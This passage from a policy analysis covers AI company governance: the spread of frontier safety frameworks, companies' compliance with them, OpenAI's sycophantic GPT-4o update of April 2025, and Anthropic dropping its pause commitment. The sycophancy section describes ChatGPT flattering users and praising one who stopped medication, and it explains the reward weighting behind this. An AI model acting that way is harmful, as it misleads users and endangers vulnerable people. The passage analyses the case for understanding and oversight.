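The failed firing probably does not explain all of this. The internal politics model predicts that people who lose a fight will lose influence, and Sutskever had lost both the fight and his board seat. But Campbell said that OpenAI had been turning from research towards products over several years, and commercial pressure would probably have squeezed the safety teams anyway. The teams might have kept more of their computing power under the old board, but those directors had not managed to secure it for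 them before the crisis.

The failed firing probably had a clearer effect on the board's power over Altman. Future directors could still dismiss him, but they would have to expect that much of the staff might leave with him. The threat of dismissal is therefore less useful in an argument about a release, and smaller powers, such as delaying a model or asking for more tests, matter relatively more.

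Employees' power to leave does not always favour the chief executive. In OpenAI's early years, its leaders discussed making national governments compete to fund the company. The New Yorker reported that they dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, although Brockman says he was never serious about it. The safety researchers who quit in 2024 had much less leverage because they left separately and hundreds of colleagues stayed.

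## The spread of safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

In December 2023, four weeks after agreeing to take Sam Altman back, OpenAI published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic had published similar rules in September, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By March 2025, twelve companies had published such rules, known as frontier safety frameworks. No law required them at the time, although governments had started asking for them.

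### From one idea to twelve policies

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a company keep its protections ahead of its models' dangerous capabilities. If tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company should not deploy it, even internally, unless it can reliably stop users from getting that help. It should also avoid developing similar models until it can protect their weights from theft. METR expected this to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought the danger was remote, because a company would have to stop only if its tests found dangerous capabilities.

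Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It also committed Anthropic to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable part. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026.

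Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). It could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and it would stop developing a model whose risk it could not bring below critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead defined "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm.

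At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too. They agreed to define which risks would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. Four more companies joined later. By METR's count, ten of the original sixteen had published a policy by March 2025, as had two other companies, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic.

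METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 2025 version checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements. Eleven policies covered the security of model weights, and eleven covered safeguards for released models. Ten included some form of accountability, and nine set capability thresholds. Nine said when or how often the company would test its models, but only seven aimed to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Eight set conditions for halting a release, and seven for halting development. Only a plan for updating the policy appeared in all twelve. Anthropic updated its policy often, and by July 2026 it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

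The policies became slightly more alike during 2025. METR's December 2025 update quotes conditions for halting a release from nine policies and conditions for halting development from eight. xAI's policy is new to the first group and Nvidia's is new to the second. But the conditions differ greatly. Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Nvidia mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". One of xAI's conditions for release was that the model be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

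Google DeepMind could accept a model's security if it matched that of similar models. If every lab used this standard, they could weaken their security together without breaking their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

The companies also worried about different dangers. Most policies covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere, which sells to businesses, focused on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

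### Why each company adopted one

Anthropic had no rival's policy to copy, and it had said in March 2023 that it planned to publish commitments of this kind, so it seems to have wanted them for its own reasons. One was to create a forcing function, a rule that makes an organization do work it might otherwise put off. Anthropic later said it had hoped the RSP would make its growing staff treat safeguards as launch requirements.

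Shared advisers supplied much of the design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* credits emerging government proposals and a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Anthropic's announcement said the framework had "inspired our approach", and METR credited Christiano with much of the thinking behind the framework. A comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* lists him among the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had also led alignment research at OpenAI.

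Government pressure probably explains the timing of OpenAI's announcement. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six that did: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI's update for the summit, dated October 26, described a Preparedness Framework in development, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. That was three weeks before the board fired Altman, so the framework was not a response to the crisis.

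OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" among its risks. METR used this term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems, and OpenAI could have taken it from METR directly or through others. But OpenAI's four-step scale and its inclusion of persuasion as a risk do not look like Anthropic's policy, so OpenAI seems to have adopted the same idea without copying Anthropic's text.

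Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. It had already described its policies for the British government, so government pressure again explains the date fairly well. The evidence for where the content came from is much weaker, because DeepMind used its own terms and by then had two published frameworks to learn from.

The Seoul promise explains most of the later adoptions. METR knew of only four policies in November 2024 but counted twelve in March 2025. The signatories had agreed to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Cohere's and xAI's documents both date from that month. Companies that were simply copying a successful rival would have had no particular reason to publish then. The pressure was mild, since governments could not fine a company that missed the deadline. It fell more heavily on companies without a framework, which had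 to write one, whereas OpenAI said that the commitments matched steps it had already taken.

Copying is more visible in the frameworks' content. Microsoft used the same four risk labels as OpenAI, from low to critical, and also aimed to keep a model's risk no higher than medium after safeguards. The labels are weak evidence of copying because software engineers rate security flaws with the same words. The medium limit is more distinctive, but Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI, so the two may have worked on the problem together. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", but this is weak evidence because the words are ordinary.

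The pioneers also seem to have borrowed ideas from later adopters. Meta's framework, from February 2025, limits attention to risks that are, among other things, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI used the same unusual phrases when it rewrote its framework two months later. The phrases could have a common source, but the two companies are unlikely to have come up with them separately.

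G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wrote its policy with help from SaferAI, the organization that later scored all twelve frameworks. Cohere's policy looks more like an independent response to its customers' needs, although a company that wanted to keep its Seoul promise with little effort might also have described risks it was already managing. There is too little evidence to choose between explanations for Magic, Naver and Nvidia.

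Governments mainly affected when companies published, while advisers and earlier policies affected what they wrote. This makes it hard to assess Anthropic's claim that its RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". Google DeepMind took eight months, and both companies faced requests from governments in the meantime. METR was also consulting several parties and expected more than one developer to have a policy within months. Anthropic's example probably helped, especially by showing that a company could make such a promise and stay in business, but some rivals would probably have published something anyway.

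### The race to the top

Anthropic wanted its rivals to copy it. In 2023, the introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* called for a "race to the top", in which companies and countries would build on one another's safety frameworks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this race is supposed to work.

When Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, some job candidates join because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk can help outsiders oversee the industry.

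If Amodei is right, prompting imitation is part of Anthropic's strategy, and it would accept the drawbacks of a practice partly to change what its rivals do. In the two-lab game, losing recruits would lower a rival's payoff from proceeding without safeguards, which could make delay worthwhile. The rival would be responding to compete for researchers, although someone who saw only the two similar policies would probably call it imitation.

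Amodei is well placed to know what recruits say, but he has a strong interest in the theory being true, and he does not name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Suppose 100 candidates turn down a rival and 30 of them mention the practice, but only 10 would have accepted if the rival had adopted it too. The rival would overestimate threefold how many recruits it lost by not adopting the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this error could still lead to safer behaviour, but the effect might disappear once the rival adopted the practice and gained fewer recruits than it expected.

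Job candidates can read a company's published safety policy, but they cannot easily check how it tests its models. Competition for staff should therefore spread policies faster than expensive changes in practice. Employees later find out what the company does, and they can leave, so a company that uses its promises to recruit takes some risk if it ignores those promises.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic can speed up the capability race at the same time. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In March 2024, for example, Anthropic had a safety policy for its rivals to match, but it also released Claude 3, which gave them a more capable model to beat. Mowshowitz argues that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account,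 a company can set a good example without being first. Amodei replies that the example is weaker from second place. Neither measures the two effects, so the argument depends largely on how much safer the copied practices make a model.

METR had seen part of this problem in 2023. It worried that cautious companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an exception that would let a company continue without adequate protections if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including pushing hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. The exception might keep careful companies from falling behind, but a company that expects to use it has less reason to prepare for a pause.

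### Whether the companies kept their promises

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has decoupled its framework from its daily practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that external assessments of compliance were still limited. Most frameworks were recent, companies published little information, and nobody had a standard way to audit them.

Some cases point in opposite directions. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4 also exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version, published in August. This looks a lot like decoupling. By contrast, Anthropic says it built better filters for dangerous biological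 and chemical requests because its RSP required them, and it began applying its stricter safeguards in May 2025. The explanation is Anthropic's own, but the filters did change its products.

The most systematic evidence concerns earlier promises. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewarded outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the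 end of 2024.

| Signed | Company scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Palantir 46.7%, Cohere 43.3%, Scale AI 40.0%, Adobe 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

(The text of the study puts Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% each, but its scores for the separate commitments add up to the figures above, which also match the reported group average.)

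Companies that signed later did less, or at least published less evidence of acting. Apple had less than six months to act before the scoring, but the signing date may not be the reason for the difference. Inflection signed in the first group and scored no better than the weakest companies in the second. The other six early signatories, which averaged 74.4%, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, by the end of 2024. They were also much closer to the frontier than most of the later signatories, so the commitments suited their businesses better. Wang and colleagues favour this last explanation.

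Some companies may have scored low because they disclosed little, not because they did little. Nor does a high score show that the promise changed anything. For instance, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to advertise that anyway. Many companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make any. The eight that did make them still averaged 83.9% on labelling.

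The safety frameworks allow another comparison of early and late adopters, although only of what they wrote:

| Company | METR's nine elements, March 2025 | SaferAI's overall score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Meta | 8 | 21% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 5 | 16% |
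| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Nvidia | 3 | 16% |
| Cohere | 3 | 8% |

The first three adopters average 29% on SaferAI's score and the other nine about 16%. SaferAI's criteria are a fairer test than METR's list because they come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR drew up its list from the first three adopters' policies, so those three were bound to get full marks. Even on SaferAI's score, Google DeepMind ranked below Meta and G42, which adopted later, though G42's result may partly reflect SaferAI's help in writing its policy. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve frameworks would score 54%, so even the leaders could have improved a lot by copying from the others.

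*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced later changes to the frameworks of seven companies, including some made in 2026. It found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies that described their revisions failed to identify 70% of these changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example of a doubling in pace from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

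Zhu argues that the difference between 70% and 52% fits decoupling, because an organization concerned with appearances would advertise improvements more than retreats. The difference could also arise if the people who write the announcements are keener on the parts they added. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as gains, the companies strengthened or added slightly more commitments than they weakened, though a count is not enough to tell which changes mattered most.

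The weakening is also hard to explain as pure decoupling. A company that ignores its policy has little reason to rewrite it, because the policy hardly constrains what the company does. When a company weakens a commitment, somebody there may have expected to have to follow it, or worried that an outsider would hold the company to it.

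## OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update, April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so OpenAI relied on its ordinary update procedure to catch problems like this one.

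The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

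Two detailed accounts explain how this happened. OpenAI published the first, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2, after a shorter statement that the software engineer Simon Willison had criticized as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is a New York Times investigation published in November and based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes people and motives that OpenAI left out, which makes it a useful check on the company's postmortem.

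### Four checks before release

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For the April update, its engineers created many versions with slightly different training. The company then had four main ways to find out whether a version was fit to release:

| Check | What it examined | Power over a launch | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to prepared questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Helped staff choose between versions | Generally good |
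| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Advice, with no formal veto | Slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model would help a malicious user, but also its answers about suicide and health | Could block a launch | Good enough to proceed |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a few real users | Strong influence, with no published pass mark | Users liked it |

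The safety evaluations were the only checks that OpenAI described as launch-blocking. It also tested for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Potentially frontier models went through further tests for dangers such as bioweapons, and testers tried to make them misbehave. An update to an existing model probably did not count as potentially frontier.

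The two accounts seem to disagree about the order of the tests. OpenAI lists the spot checks before the A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the spot check, which staff called a "vibe check", as a further hurdle after the A/B tests. If they are right, the experts had to argue against favourable numbers that their colleagues had already seen.

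### How the flattery arose

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

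An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can together cause harm. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. Suppose each of three changes then shifts ten percentage points of weight from the main signal to users' ratings. With any one change, the honest answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.62. With all three, each signal has half the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Engineers who tested the changes separately would have approved all of them.

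In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But OpenAI had already used people's preferences in training before the thumbs signal. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article published by To Vima, reports that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. This may be why the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

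### Why the update passed

The organizational process model predicts that a problem nobody measures will not stop a launch. OpenAI's release procedure had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the procedure. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have copied the idea.

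The A/B tests measured user responses that flattery affected, but OpenAI counted the effect as an improvement. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A small test would also have revealed little about rare harms. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If the rate was similar in April, a test on 10,000 people would have included about seven such users, who might well have given the flattering answers a thumbs-up.

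The process model fits the case well so far, but its simplest form wrongly implies that nobody noticed the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI says it considered withholding the update based on their impressions alone. It went ahead because the users in the test had responded well. Someone therefore made a choice, weighing precise figures against a vague unease. Bounded rationality explains this better than the unthinking use of a checklist.

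OpenAI measured hallucinations and deception, but neither would normally have blocked a launch. This also suggests the narrower prediction that measuring a problem will stop a release only if the rules allow a bad result to block it or someone is willing to act on that result.

The previous update, released in March and known inside OpenAI as GG, is stronger evidence for the routine explanation because it was also too flattering. After the April failure, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no argument inside OpenAI over GG's release. Since the same kind of fault got through twice and only one release is known to have caused a dispute, the dispute probably was not the main reason the fault got through.

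### Whether OpenAI traded safety for engagement

A less charitable explanation is that executives knew the update was risky and released it to increase usage. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By April 2025 his product team was treating the share of users who returned each day or week as an important measure of success. The version the team chose, known internally as HH, did well on that measure. OpenAI's postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track but does not mention return rates.

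According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Times investigation shows that management approved the release to put engagement first. The investigation is more cautious. It reports that performance metrics outweighed the vibe check, but it does not describe anyone approving HH while expecting it to harm users.

OpenAI had warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked some lieutenants to investigate. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely or distressed people use chatbots more. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable,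 it was foreseen". She based this on a 2020 debate about Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology.

But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and employees seem to have connected these warnings only after the April failure. HH had raised daily use in testing, so its quick withdrawal is also evidence against a deliberate trade for higher use. That evidence is weak, because public ridicule had made HH hard to keep.

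Georgetown Law points to other signs of haste that spring, including a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The reported cuts may reflect the company's priorities, but they explain this failure less well, because more time for the existing tests would not have produced a test for sycophancy.

The trade-off explanation fits what OpenAI did after April much better. OpenAI restored GG, although GG was sycophantic too, because reverting to an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It apparently made this choice knowingly, but the choice favoured capability as much as engagement. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers when users protested. In October Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users and promised to keep it available to paying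 adults for the time being.

Employees credited GPT-4o with big increases in daily users, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep it. The company retired the model in February 2026. It said publicly that few people still used GPT-4o, while people briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, so OpenAI had much less to lose by removing it than it would have had the previous August.

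### Whether one team overruled another

Under the internal politics model, the release would be a defeat for Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the Times that the team had found HH "off". HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but reported only a strange tone in the formal review. OpenAI also admits that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But the postmortem describes the warning more vaguely than the employees do, and OpenAI had a reason to prefer the vaguer version.

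People's positions did match their jobs, as the politics model predicts: the product team relied on usage, and the tone team objected to the tone. But there is little evidence of bargaining. OpenAI released the update in full rather than compromising on, for example, a week's delay or a larger trial. Neither account names the person who approved the release, and Georgetown Law was still asking who it was in July. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said publicly that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used user feedback. That is a technical explanation, though a serving employee would probably have avoided saying that her colleagues had overruled her.

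The testers seem to have been overruled mainly because the procedure gave them no veto. Google's reviewers also had no veto when they objected to Bard in 2023, but they had written in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. No comparable document about HH has become public.

Lawsuits could produce a record of who approved the April update. In early 2026 a California judge combined 13 cases against OpenAI over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. One complaint, described by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, alleges that OpenAI and Altman rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. That accusation concerns the model in general and doesn't show who approved the April update. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported on December 1, 2026 that the families were still waiting to learn whether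 the company could be held legally responsible.

### What became of the promised changes

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would give expert testers more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known faults. OpenAI said it had not proactively announced the April update, although Altman had posted about it on the day. Most of these remedies add or strengthen a step close to the one that failed, as the process model predicts after a visible failure.

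OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for its next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores on prepared conversations of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so some improvement on its own tests was to be expected.

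Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford also found improvements when they compared the two models in October. GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems, but it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, from 2026, reports safety evaluations, including for mental health, for an incremental release. In April 2025, OpenAI had released an incremental update with little detail in the release notes.

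There is less evidence about whether bad behaviour can now stop a launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, even from internal use. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced these tests along with other controls on a model that was very capable at cyberattacks and could act autonomously. The tests show that some kinds of behaviour can now block a model, but not necessarily that an irritating or flattering personality can. The best evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back because testers disliked it, despite good A/B results, but a company has little reason to publicize an update it didn't release.

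The commercial pressure that favoured HH also continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

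## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which no longer committed the company to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models. Unlike OpenAI, whose flattering update reached users because no rule prevented it, Anthropic had a clear rule but dropped it before it had ever required a pause.

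### The old promise and its exceptions

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set out how a pause would work. If tests showed that a model in training was close to the next level of danger, Anthropic would stop training until it had defined that level and put the matching security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a submission to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

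Under the original exception, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not count, and Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

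Version 2.0, from October 2024, greatly widened the exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. By version 2.2, from May 2025, a pause had also become more of a last resort. If the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, which it expected to do only rarely.

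### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest. The main one is to keep protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025. More demanding standards, including security that could stop state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors were careless, but now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

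Two new documents are meant to make up for this. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as research on unusually strong security, that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. If it thinks the industry's risk is high but continues partly because competitors would create that risk anyway, it must explain its comparison with them and what it has done to promote regulation. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Outside review is required only if a report covers an extremely capable model and omits important information, or if the company's trust asks for a review.

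Appendix A, on competitors, still requires a delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it must also delay to match them. Neither rule applies to a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic worries about most. If four competitors each had an independent 70% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all four could make it would be only 24%.

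Later versions kept this structure. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4, from July, it had added that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it did not promise to. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to show the completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Fewer people can therefore check whether the public version hides something important, although Anthropic now has to disclose that each redaction exists.

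### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace, that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had not acted, and that no company could build the strongest safeguards by itself.

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, it would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It admits that this situation has not arisen yet. GovAI accepts that the problem is real, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects a careless competitor to become an excuse for almost any release. He also thinks that other companies become less willing to make sacrifices for safety when Anthropic endorses the logic of a race. He says Anthropic was arguably in the lead by then, which would have given it some room to wait.

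Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes some companies close behind Anthropic would see its pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-lab game, both labs preferred mutual delay to a mutual race, but no promise from Anthropic will restrain a competitor that prefers to race. He also expects that a pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted governments to act, and that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk will get much less attention. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has tried a pause of this kind.

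There is better evidence that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic says its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, a more powerful model is available. Anthropic has also had to redefine its threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0, in versions 3.1 and 3.4, which suggests that the difficulty is not just an excuse.

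Still, the old policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Ambiguity therefore made it harder to convince outsiders of the danger, but Anthropic could still apply its own rule. Anthropic had also chosen some of the vagueness. A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that version 2.0 had made the red lines "more implicit and ambiguous" by dropping predefined tests. Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests could miss new dangers. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear tripwires the danger could increase slowly and never set off an alarm.

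The premise about government is broadly true at the federal level, where Anthropic found more interest in competitiveness than safety. California, New York and the European Union have passed rules requiring safety frameworks, but these mostly require transparency rather than particular safeguards. GovAI replies that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Amodei has rarely described the situation with enough urgency. Anthropic helps shape political opinion, so it can't treat that opinion entirely as an outside constraint. Karnofsky said the lack of regulation was old news by February 2026, so this premise does little to explain why the change came then.

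Anthropic supports its claim about the strongest safeguards by citing a report from the research organization RAND, which found that its highest security standard, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the main standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is SL4, one level lower, and RAND's finding about SL5 does not show that SL4 is unachievable. Karnofsky argues separately that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed attackers within about two years without a pause or a comparable slowdown.

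That may well be right, but it is exactly the situation in which Anthropic had promised to pause. The difficulty of the safeguards is a reason to drop the promise only if pausing alone would do more harm than good, so most of the argument depends on the first premise.

### Who had believed the promise

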